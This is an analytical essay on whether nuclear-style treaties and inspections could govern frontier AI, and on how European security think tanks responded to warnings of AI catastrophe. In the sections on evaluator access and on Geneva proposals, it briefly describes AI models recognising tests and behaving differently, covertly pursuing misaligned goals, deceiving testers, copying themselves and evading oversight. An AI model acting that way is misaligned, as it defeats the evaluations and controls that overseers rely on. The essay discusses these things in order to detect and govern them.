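The worst case for advanced AI is human extinction, which would be worse than a nuclear war because a nuclear war might leave survivors. Even a convinced sceptic of AI risk can accept this, since the comparison is only about how bad the outcome would be, not how likely it is.

The likelihood of this outcome is still a matter of judgement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) collect some estimates in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants superintelligence stopped. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad result, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That year, Bengio put the chance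 of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance would be intolerable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

If the estimate is even close to right, that argument is hard to answer, and it would still have force at 1 per cent. But the AI researchers rely on informed opinion and disagree widely, whereas an engineer estimating the chance of a reactor accident can use the failure rates of pumps and valves. The researchers' numbers justify precautions and paying for research into the danger, but they do not show that AI is already as well established a threat as nuclear war. Browne's statement that today's warning concerns a greater threat than the 1945 warning did needs that stronger evidence.

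Afina and Lewis rejected claims that AI poses a "catastrophic" or existential risk. Their view of catastrophic risk has held up less well, because developers have since taken biological misuse seriously enough to add safeguards against it. Extinction is still about as conjectural as they said.

### How nuclear inspectors work

A state declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they count fuel rods or containers of powder, measure some of them independently and compare the results with the operator's records. If the records list more uranium than the inspectors find, some of it may have gone to a weapons programme. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. The US Department of Energy (2021) also lists environmental sampling, which can detect traces of work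 that a state did not declare.

Nuclear inspectors judge how much missing material matters by the "significant quantity", which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center describes as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. They also need to detect a loss before anyone can turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

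In 2024 IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, under safeguards that covered 190 states. It is much harder to establish that a state has declared everything. In its response to the report for 2025, the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted that the agency had reached this "broader conclusion" for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

The IAEA's safeguards depend on access. Afina and Lewis called them extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, and counted Iran as a success "thus far". In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations and access it could not rule out that material had been diverted. War then stopped all field inspections there in February, and the head of the IAEA (2026) told his board in June that inspectors had since visited only the Bushehr power station. The IAEA cannot force a government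 to admit inspectors, and an AI agency would have the same weakness.

### What could inspectors of AI count?

The closest equivalent to uranium is the specialised chip. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, which are expensive, bulky in large numbers and use a lot of electricity. Very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces nearly all the advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines that print them. Afina and Lewis noted that training could require supercomputers, but they based their argument on how widely people use finished AI. A treaty on frontier AI would probably control training, which does have a physical bottleneck.

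Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how complete such a count could be. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, however, and Epoch has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. New chips should be easier to follow, because inspectors could start at the few factories that make them.

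Inspectors would next have to check what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, proposes a system close to the bookkeeping used for nuclear material. A company would declare its training runs. Inspectors would repeat parts of those runs on secure computers to check the declaration, and use power meters to estimate the data centre's total computing. If the declared runs did not account for that total, someone may have trained a secret model.

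Baker and colleagues describe five other methods that could back this up, including security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower schemes need little new technology, but the hardware methods could probably be evaded until engineers have solved a long list of problems. Simpler tools already exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) borrows joint monitoring of entrances from START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, so that nobody can carry chips out unnoticed. It estimates that this could be feasible in under two years.

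Hidden data centres are the greatest difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by spotting its cooling equipment. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. These figures assume that nobody is hiding the building. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even 100,000 chips could run under the sea, though only in demanding conditions, and that an ordinary-looking industrial building would be an easier disguise.

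Whether this ruins a treaty depends on where the treaty sets its limit on training runs. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would allow no more than 16 H100s together outside monitored sites. An H100 running at half its top speed, which is realistic, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 16 of them would take two years to reach the limit, the hundred in the container less than four months, and the 10,000 that a satellite might barely detect little more than a day. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which would take the 10,000 chips over three years. The treaty could still work under the higher limit if inspectors missed a fair number of small sites, but under the lower one they could miss hardly any.

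The limit would also have to fall over time, because a given amount of computing produces a more capable model as algorithms improve. The explosive potential of a kilogram of enriched uranium, by contrast, has not changed since 1977, when advisers to the IAEA proposed figures for the significant quantity. Because better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions and includes the loss of privacy among their drawbacks.

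### What inspectors could not count

Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Weights are a computer file, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that anyone with access can copy and distribute them without the physical constraints that apply to nuclear material. The basic method of nuclear safeguards, counting items such as fuel rods to see whether any are missing, doesn't work for weights because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Once a developer has published the weights, guarding them serves no purpose. Afina and Lewis were therefore right about finished models.

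Measuring capability is a separate problem. An inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, which is a good indication of whether it would work in a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds no equivalent measurement for what an AI system can do. The number of training operations is a rough substitute, and Baker and colleagues concede that inspectors could verify a limit on it perfectly without anyone knowing whether the limit prevents the danger.

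Similar controls are therefore plausible for large training runs in known data centres, if governments pay to develop the equipment and let inspectors in. They are much less plausible for small hidden sites, and they fail for weights that have already spread. Afina and Lewis's conclusion was too sweeping when applied to training, the stage that matters most to Browne, because someone has to train a superintelligence before its weights can escape.

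Specialists disagree about whether the analogy is still worth using. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation expert, had rejected the agency model a few weeks before Afina and Lewis, in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). Horowitz and Kahn, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), argue that the analogy inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. At the European Leadership Network, which Browne chairs, Jones accepted most of the technical objections in *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (2025) but drew the opposite lesson, that nuclear experts should help AI companies improve their safety policies and bring rival governments together. Some of his worries concern AI in nuclear command, which is a different question, but his main point does not depend on them, because people who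 have negotiated inspections with an adversary know things that AI researchers don't.

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, supports Jones's position in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works. She argues that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because failed nuclear policies also offer lessons. Most of the failures she reviews are political.

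### Would states agree for the same reasons?

Browne thinks that a ban should appeal to every government, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. He would be right if the main powers all believed that they could not control superintelligence. Agreement should then be easier than it was for nuclear weapons, which do give their owners power. But a government that expects to keep control sees an enormous military and economic advantage in superintelligence, and so does a government that suspects its rival expects to keep control.

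The United States and the Soviet Union did share a belief about the bomb after 1945, but that was not enough for them to agree on international control. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the dangerous parts of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one study that Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as a scheme to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop weapons spreading to others. China would probably raise the same objection to an AI plan that locked in an American lead.

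*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the NPT as a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, while states that had them promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty offer its members security and access to computing for permitted uses. Their ban would also apply to the United States and China, so it would be more equal than the NPT and would require the strongest powers to give up more.

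*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up Cold War arms control until the early 1970s, when the two sides settled for satellites, seismographs and spying. An AI agreement could begin the same way, since satellites can observe a country without its permission. But satellites would show only that a large data centre exists, not what its owners are training, so a treaty on superintelligence would need on-site inspections much sooner than the early nuclear treaties did.

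Nuclear history also gives little reason to expect that a global institution for AI could be built quickly. *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the hope of building one fast enough "likely a pipe dream". Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty they propose does not exist.

This matters for the order of Browne's plan. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Britain has far less of the world's computing, so a British ban would delay superintelligence by less, perhaps not at all. It could still be useful as the first national commitment to a global ban, and PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* urges Andy Burnham's government to take that role. The nearest nuclear precedent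 is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states without such weapons negotiated in the hope of shaming the others. No nuclear-armed state, including Britain, has joined it.

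## What did the defence institutes RUSI and IISS publish on catastrophic AI risk?

RUSI published at least three guest commentaries on frontier AI in 2025 and 2026. The strongest was Des Browne's, which called for a ban on superintelligence. The other two appeared after the Paris summit of February 2025, when governments had largely stopped discussing the danger, and were about who might resume the discussion. RUSI's own researchers also wrote about frontier models, but mainly about who should be allowed to examine them and how to prevent their theft. IISS seems to have published much less, based on a limited search.

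### A separate channel for security risks

In 2025 RUSI published a guest commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs AI:FAR, a University of Cambridge programme that studies the risks of advanced AI. In it he admitted that he and many others in AI safety had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. Earlier, in AI:FAR's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, he had called the declaration an important step forward and seen in it an international consensus that frontier AI carries significant risks.

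He thought Bletchley was unique because it took seriously, "at least implicitly", the idea that companies might succeed in building AGI. The qualifier is necessary because the declaration never mentions AGI. The roundtable on loss of control supports his reading better, since ministers would have little reason to discuss that subject unless systems far more capable than GPT-4 were on the way.

In Paris, he wrote, discussion of risk was "excised". People presented work on new threats or companies' safety frameworks at hastily arranged events in hotels around the city, and Bengio's team got a back room for its new report. He also noticed that speakers said little about present harms.

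Much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's urgency comes from forecasts by the heads of AI companies. Altman had reportedly told the US president that AGI would arrive during his term. Amodei had written that AI better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks would come "almost certainly" by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2026. Both men had companies to finance, so their forecasts are weak evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh also treats the hundreds of billions of dollars committed to AI infrastructure as a sign that insiders expect something very big, but investors may simply have believed the same forecasts. The rapid progress he cites on difficult tests of maths, coding and visual reasoning is better evidence. These doubts do not undermine his conclusion, which is only that it would be reckless to ignore the possibility that the companies will do what they say. That reasoning should be familiar to defence analysts,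 since armed forces plan for many wars they do not expect.

The next summit was due in India, and he advised against trying to steer it back to Bletchley's agenda. He feared that a meeting covering growth, inclusion and extreme risk would set the advocates of each against one another and produce weak agreements on all three. He wanted governments to handle the security of the most advanced models separately, with technical and security experts closely involved. Britain and the United States would begin, because they had the strongest testing institutes and most of the leading companies. Allies could join later through the international network of AI safety institutes. China would be harder to include, and he thought a country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, might help.

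He expected rival states to agree first about criminals and other non-state attackers. China, the United States and Britain all have far more networks to defend than any gang does, so each gains if powerful models are harder to hijack, even while they compete to build the best ones.

### What a narrower agenda gives up

The obvious loss is attention to everyday harm, a concern Francine Bennett raised at Chatham House in 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh answers that bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G20 already work on those problems. This would be more convincing if Washington had supported those bodies. He himself mentions a Times report that the United States insisted that the Paris statement not refer to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations.

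The Times report also weakens his claim that Americans would accept a narrower agenda more easily. If officials objected even to the words "existential risk", a channel for dealing with such risks might get no further than a broad summit. He could reply that they would still discuss cyberattacks and bioweapons, and later events partly support this. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI research paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), describes how the US government refocused its testing institute on national security in 2025. Its tasks now include looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. A narrow security mandate therefore survived in Washington, but the institute directs that work at rivals instead of sharing it with them. A channel built around hostile states could easily leave out loss of control, which Ó hÉigeartaigh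 thought a race between the leading nations would make more likely.

Cooperation against criminals has a similar limit, because a government that runs its own hacking operations may be willing to help stop fraud but refuse any rule that would bind its own hackers. Michael Frank warned in a 2023 commentary for CSIS that countries' interests in AI cybersecurity "diverge dramatically". *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a research paper whose lead author is RUSI senior research fellow Louise Marie Hurel, gives a later example. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

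Hurel writes mainly about a US decision that shut out America's allies. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to avoid the difficulties of complying. About ten days earlier, an executive order had provided for the US government to get a "voluntary" first look at certain models before release. The threshold for which models qualify is classified.

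Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a different channel from an American export order, and he wanted allies inside it. But his channel would depend on American consent, and the order showed British and European users how quickly Washington could withdraw that consent. Hurel's comparison is with the EU, whose AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, but under published articles of the AI Act, so outsiders know its powers. Governments can therefore examine dangerous models through a specialised body without hiding the rules from everyone else.

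The proposal is strongest as a plan for testing models, because testers can compare results without first agreeing about growth, climate or discrimination. The network of institutes had ten founding members, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes. The proposal is less promising as a way to secure restraint between rivals. It would also need published rules and a way for countries that build no frontier models to join, because a serious failure would harm them too.

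### The "AI safety winter"

In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), a guest commentary for RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet feared that work on AI safety would collapse, as funding for AI and interest in it had during the "AI winters" of past decades. Campos founded SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and Touzet worked there on policy.

They were as critical of the Paris summit as Ó hÉigeartaigh was. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the summit. But they found some reasons for hope elsewhere.

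One was the side events, where they saw progress over the previous year in research on managing AI risk. They name no paper, method or result, so a reader cannot judge how large the progress was. Even substantial progress by researchers would be little evidence that ministers were listening.

Their evidence from Brussels is firmer. They saw promising rules on frontier models in the first drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the final code of July 2025 contains at least one strong commitment. According to Hurel and colleagues, companies that sign agree to give independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, including, where appropriate, versions of a model without its safeguards. The code does not define "appropriate access", so a company can still argue about how much access it has to give. Campos and Touzet also mention Ursula von der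 Leyen's idea of a European AI research council modelled on CERN, which was then only a proposal in her political guidelines.

Campos and Touzet are least convincing on Britain. The British government had refused to sign the Paris statement, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. They took this, together with continued investment in the AISI and a programme at the research agency ARIA, as a sign that Britain might defend the legacy of Bletchley. They may be right, but the refusal is weaker evidence than the spending. The United States also refused to sign, apparently for quite different reasons, and a British government that merely wanted to stay close to Washington would have done the same.

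On this basis they proposed that Britain and the EU form an "AI risk management bloc" and present themselves as champions of safe AI. The two have complementary strengths, since the EU has a law that it can enforce in a large market and Britain has an institute that assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. A company that wanted European customers would have to meet the bloc's standards. This would work only if the company wanted those customers enough to accept the standards, and it would not affect a model that a laboratory in California uses only internally. Campos and Touzet concede that Britain and the EU cannot solve the international problem alone.

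For future summits they suggested two tracks, one on governing frontier AI and one on its public benefits, with more participants in the second. That would keep both subjects at the same event, which Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against. If the two-track format failed, they wanted a new forum inspired by the Geneva conference of 1955, where governments shared technical knowledge about civil nuclear energy at the height of the Cold War. They said the promise of peaceful benefits had brought states together, which gave them a place to discuss the dangers.

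Geneva is a good example, but it supports a combined agenda better than a separate one, because the benefits attracted governments. Sharing nuclear knowledge also carried risks. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A similar conference on AI would have to decide which knowledge is safe to share, and the same technical insight often makes a model both more useful and more dangerous.

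### What RUSI's own researchers wrote

The largest piece of staff work found at RUSI is a May 2026 research paper by Hurel and Elijah Glantz, both research fellows, and Daniel Cuthbert, an associate fellow. It addresses a security problem with outside evaluation. Evaluators cannot check a model properly unless its developer gives them access, but each person with access is another route by which secrets can leak. The researchers held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all.

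Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An evaluator with the least access can only question the model and read its answers. This can reveal some dangerous behaviour but little about its cause, and nobody can try every question. An evaluator with partial access may also see the probability the model gave to each word, or retrain it on new data. An evaluator with full access has the weights, the training data and the developer's own findings. Hurel and colleagues think full access probably gives the most accurate picture of the risks, but it also exposes the most material to theft.

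Their central tool is a table that rates the severity of seven security risks for each of six types of access. The risks include theft of the model, compromised passwords and accidental exposure. The remedies come from ordinary information security. For example, an evaluator should get only the access that the test requires, and should lose it when the test ends.

The paper treats catastrophic risk as something for evaluators to test. It mentions tests of whether a model could help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and of whether it pursues "misaligned goals" or engages in deception or sabotage. It also introduces Apollo Research, which looks for models covertly pursuing such goals. The Bletchley roundtables raised the same worries in less technical terms. But the paper's recommendations address security breaches during testing. A reader who thought loss of control impossible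 could accept all of them, because a model that helps hackers also needs outside testing, and companies would want to protect their property in any case. By that standard, the paper translates worries about catastrophic risk into technical terms but does not adopt them.

The same RUSI team held an event on evaluators' access to AI models at the institute's Brussels office on 12 May 2026. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, Hurel's summary of the discussion, records participants' concern about "evaluation awareness", where a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers has little chance of noticing this. Participants thought evaluators might need to see the model's raw reasoning and internal representations. Access therefore matters to anyone who fears loss of control, because it affects whether people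 outside the company could detect a model that was hiding a tendency to undermine control.

RUSI's project page, *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, names Google as the sponsor of this work and lists members from Google and Google DeepMind alongside evaluators such as METR. Google is one of the developers that outsiders want to examine, so it has a large stake in how much access counts as "sufficient", which the authors chose not to define. Nothing in the paper shows that Google influenced that choice, and the authors also set out the case for full access, which is an uncomfortable one for a developer.

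Hurel's sharper June commentary warns that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving from open politics to a few officials and companies. She calls this securitisation, and uses the word "existential" in defining that term, not in describing AI. Her examples of catastrophic risk are disinformation and cyberattacks, which are far less severe than mass death. She also fears that attention to frontier AI will distract people from basic security, such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing. Her concern is fair for cybercrime, but these measures would do little against an AI system that its operators could no longer correct.

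Hurel accepts that frontier AI deserves security attention in some respects. She criticises what governments do with the warning and leaves open whether it is true. She wants governments and companies to publish what triggers a review and what makes someone a trusted partner. Because formal standards take years, she would begin with minimum disclosure rules. She does not discuss the risk that developers could use a published threshold to stay just below it.

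Little has turned up from RUSI's staff on catastrophic AI risk before 2025. A single web search found no comments by them on the Bletchley summit, and there was no similar search for AGI or superintelligence, so such texts may well exist. The closest text found is by Patrick Hinton, a visiting fellow at RUSI until August 2023, and was published by the Azure Forum. *The AI Safety Summit and Security* (Hinton, 2023) introduces frontier AI as powerful models that could spread widely and that people could misuse.

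### Did only outsiders give the strongest warnings?

In the RUSI texts found, Browne wrote of extinction and wanted a ban. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted a dedicated international process because many experts consider the technology an existential threat. Campos and Touzet were milder, but also asked governments to build institutions specifically for frontier risk. The staff texts contain no comparable demand based on the risk that people might lose control of AI.

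The papers differ just as clearly in tone. The guests write as advocates who think time is short, and Ó hÉigeartaigh closes by saying that the stakes may soon be too high for countries not to cooperate. Hurel and colleagues write for people who will soon have to run a testing programme, and they focus on defining "access" rather than on how AI might cause a catastrophe.

The head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, has discussed loss of control over AI more directly than the RUSI staff texts, in which misaligned behaviour is one item in a list of tests. In his annual speech on threats in October 2025, he raised "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library. He called this a potential future risk and said only that his service needed to scope it out.

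A minister persuaded by Browne would still need people who could tell how close a model was to escaping control, and those people would need access to the model. RUSI's own researchers have worked on that problem in far more detail than any of its guests.

### IISS

Seven web searches for IISS publications on catastrophic AI risk returned no pages from the institute's website. The searches combined the names of its journal *Survival*, its *Strategic Comments* and its online analysis with terms such as Bletchley, existential risk, AGI, superintelligence and frontier models. They did not cover the annual *Strategic Survey* or use the website's search function, so they are poor evidence that IISS published nothing on the subject.

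The only relevant material is in the April–May 2026 issue of IISS's *Survival*. According to the publisher's summary, Paul Fraioli, who has edited *Strategic Comments*, expects that the problems that absorb people most as AI advances will be social and cultural. This could mean that he thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but it could equally mean that social problems will take up most of people's time, which someone who feared a catastrophe might also believe. One sentence of summary is not enough to count him as a critic of the warning about catastrophic risk. Two other articles in the issue are about AI in warfare, a more usual subject for the institute.

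### What a guest warning shows about an institute

RUSI prints practically the same disclaimer under commentaries by guests and by staff, that the views are the author's and do not represent RUSI's. The copyright line distinguishes the two, since guests keep the rights to their texts and RUSI owns the rights to Hurel's. Strictly speaking, none of these commentaries states the institute's position, so it makes more sense to look at what RUSI has paid its researchers to study.

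RUSI invites outsiders to send short pitches and says it will reply if a proposal fits its research interests, so an editor presumably thought each guest's subject fitted them. Browne himself was also an attraction, because RUSI's readers listen to former defence secretaries. The publication of three commentaries in two years also suggests that by 2025 the editors did not consider the risks of AGI too far-fetched for a defence audience.

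The disclaimer is routine, so we cannot infer from it whether the staff agreed. A guest commentary also shows little commitment from an institute. It requires only a little editing, whereas the paper on access took three workshops and several months, and an editor can use guests to cover a subject that none of its staff work on. A staff paper that answered a guest's argument, or built on it, would be much better evidence of what RUSI's researchers think. Hurel and Browne both published with RUSI in June 2026 on what governments should do about the most powerful AI, but neither discusses the other's main worry.

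## How did ECFR, SWP and other continental institutes respond?

Continental researchers disagreed about the warning more openly than those in London. The head of a security institute in Geneva repeated the extinction statement under his own name and asked Washington and Beijing to act on it. A fellow at Carnegie Europe in Brussels asked whose interests such statements serve. Most of the other texts found, including the only one from ECFR, treat AI as a question of competition, crime or market rules. The searches found nothing by SWP, probably because they were too shallow.

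### Geneva's case for cooperation

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) is an international foundation that trains diplomats, officials and officers. Its executive director, Thomas Greminger, is a Swiss diplomat who from 2017 to 2020 ran the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members include Russia and Western governments. He gives his view in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (GCSP, 2026), originally written for the South China Morning Post.

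Greminger begins with Donald Trump's remark that whoever wins the AI race will probably win, period. In response, he cites the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and warns that an unrestrained race could have irreversible consequences. He says people could lose control of autonomous systems altogether, but he sees the most acute risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

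He does not expect rivals to trust each other. Great powers and powerful companies want to use AI for their own advantage, and he calls the international efforts so far "disjointed and reactive". But no responsible country wants a catastrophe, so a shared sense of threat may be enough to start talks. He saw signs of this in July 2026, when Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent AI risks and the two governments seemed to be exploring how to keep the most powerful models from malign actors. He recommends a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, a light framework in which states would agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and a collective response.

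This counts as adoption, because the compact would have no purpose without the risk of catastrophe. Greminger runs the institute that published him, whereas at RUSI only guests went this far. The idea for the compact came from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank led by Sundeep Waslekar. According to ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and conflict, GCSP co-hosted the launch of the group's report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, and Greminger gave a keynote. The report's gravest category of risk is an irreversible loss of control, which could involve systems that copy themselves, acquire resources or deceive their testers. It also suggests that countries that build no frontier models could use their markets, public purchasing and minerals to bargain for safer ones.

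GCSP had already published a more philosophical piece that February. In *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, Al-Rodhan (2026) warns that humanity may become the first species to engineer the end of its own primacy. He also asks what moral status advanced machines should have, a question far outside a security institute's usual work.

Greminger's precedents for cooperation are uneven. He cites work on the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation, as well as two recent UN treaties, one on cybercrime and one on the oceans. These show that governments with opposed world views can sign agreements. But the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had substitutes, and no country expected to dominate the world by continuing to make them. Climate change is a weak example of success, since the COP31 conference later in 2026 ended without a final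 agreement. The cybercrime convention targets criminals and largely does not cover governments' own hackers.

The precedents therefore support the misuse part of his case. The United States and China can both want to keep a dangerous model from terrorists without giving anything up. To prevent a loss of control, they would have to restrain their own laboratories, and only the nuclear precedent resembles that.

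Four days after GCSP posted Greminger's essay, the Brookings Institution in Washington published a much gloomier discussion of the same summer's diplomacy, with a title that refers to a widening US-China divide. In it, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) noted that China wanted to build alternative institutions for AI governance. This was partly a European reading, since Andrea Renda works at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. A compact with a collective response needs at least one institution that both governments will use, and they can build rival institutions even if they fear the same disaster.

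### Would a 72-hour reporting rule work?

In July 2026 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished a Forbes essay, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), that contains a more detailed plan. The essay promotes the same Strategic Foresight Group report and lists four dangers on which governments supposedly agree: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot reliably control. It concedes that the last is the most debated.

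Under the plan, governments would give extra scrutiny to models trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations if they also had abilities well beyond those of earlier models. These models would be tested for the four dangers before release. After release, companies would report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

The evidence for agreement is weaker than the title implies. It includes an American bill that was still a discussion draft, a framework from the Emirati company G42, and a voluntary US scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. These documents describe similar dangers, but they apply to very different parties, and some are not binding.

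The incident rule is the most practical proposal. The essay's definition of a critical incident covers theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failure of biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. New York's RAISE Act already sets a reporting window of about 72 hours, and California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents. The essay's argument for the 72-hour window is that aviation, nuclear power and public health use similar ones and did not wait for treaties.

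The 72-hour figure is right for aviation, at least in Europe, where a 2014 EU regulation gives airlines 72 hours to report a serious occurrence to the authorities after learning of it. In public health, the World Health Organization's rules give states 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify the organisation, also 72 in total. But an American nuclear power plant that declares an emergency must tell the regulator within an hour, and has up to 60 days to submit its full written report.

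The claim about treaties is weaker. Governments signed a convention on air navigation in 1919, when commercial flying had barely begun, and the Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges them to investigate crashes of one another's aircraft. The health rules are binding international law. Nuclear operators reported to national regulators before any treaty required it, but the duty to warn other countries came with a convention in 1986, after Chernobyl. These cases support starting with national reporting rules, but give much less reason to think that international reporting will develop without a treaty.

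Everyone notices an airliner crash, and investigators can compare the flight recorder with thousands of normal flights, but a company may never notice that someone has copied its weights. The 72 hours could start only when the company found out, so a careless company would have more time than a vigilant one. A good rule would therefore also require companies to look for incidents.

The definition also needs to be more precise. Theft and harmful cyberattacks are fairly clear, but "behaviors outside intended limits" would include a customer-service chatbot that swears. A regulator who received every such report would struggle to find the important ones. Nuclear regulators use a seven-level scale to separate minor events from disasters, and AI regulators would need something similar.

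Seventy-two hours would be soon enough for other developers to learn from a mistake, but far too late for anyone to help contain a system that was copying itself. The nuclear practice of sending an alert within the hour and an analysis later suits that danger better. The essay already makes the nuclear comparison, and it would be stronger if it had also adopted this practice.

### What Paris lost

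In the week of the Paris summit, the European Policy Centre (EPC), a Brussels think tank, published *The Paris Summit* (Torchio and Tasin, 2025), which lamented the loss of the Bletchley agenda. Giulia Torchio, a policy analyst at the EPC, and Francesco Tasin, then its AI fellow, saw the new safety institutes as the best result of the earlier summits. Even in Seoul, when public interest was already declining, ten countries and the EU pledged to set up these institutes and connect them.

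Torchio and Tasin wrote that this effort nearly stopped in Paris. The final statement contained no substantial commitment to safety, although Bengio's team had just completed its full report. They welcomed Macron's wider agenda and investments but did not think these made up for the failure.

They read the American and British refusals to sign as evidence of a "troubling crisis of multilateralism", caused by Trump's politics and the race with China. Vance's speech and his delegation's objections to the text support this reading for the United States. For Britain, they cite only the spokesperson's remark about the national interest. Britain's other complaint, about national security, was, if sincere, a request for more attention to dangerous models. Campos and Touzet saw Britain's refusal as a reason for hope, but it is too ambiguous to support either reading.

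Torchio and Tasin proposed that Europe respond with ambition, partnership and enforcement. Ambition meant welcoming the new talk of growth and competing for talent and money by caring about the environmental and social harms that Washington disregarded. This advice may be good, but it does not depend on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

Partnership depends more on the risk. The EPC called the summit series the best remaining hope for coordinating on safety, and noted that Brazil, India and China had all acknowledged AI's dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by contrast, advised moving discussion of the most advanced models out of the summits and into separate talks. The New Delhi statement supports his view, since it contained no concrete commitments on regulation. In defence of the EPC's position, the summits kept governments in touch when Washington might not have joined anything narrower.

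On enforcement, Torchio and Tasin wanted Europe to defend its existing digital laws against Vance and Elon Musk. They named the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, which govern online platforms and personal data and were not written to test whether a model can help make a pathogen. They also opposed withdrawing the proposed AI Liability Directive, which is more relevant to catastrophic risk because it would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. They sincerely regretted the loss of the Bletchley agenda, but two of their three recommendations are mainly about Europe's standing and would make sense without that agenda.

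### Whom does talk of extinction serve?

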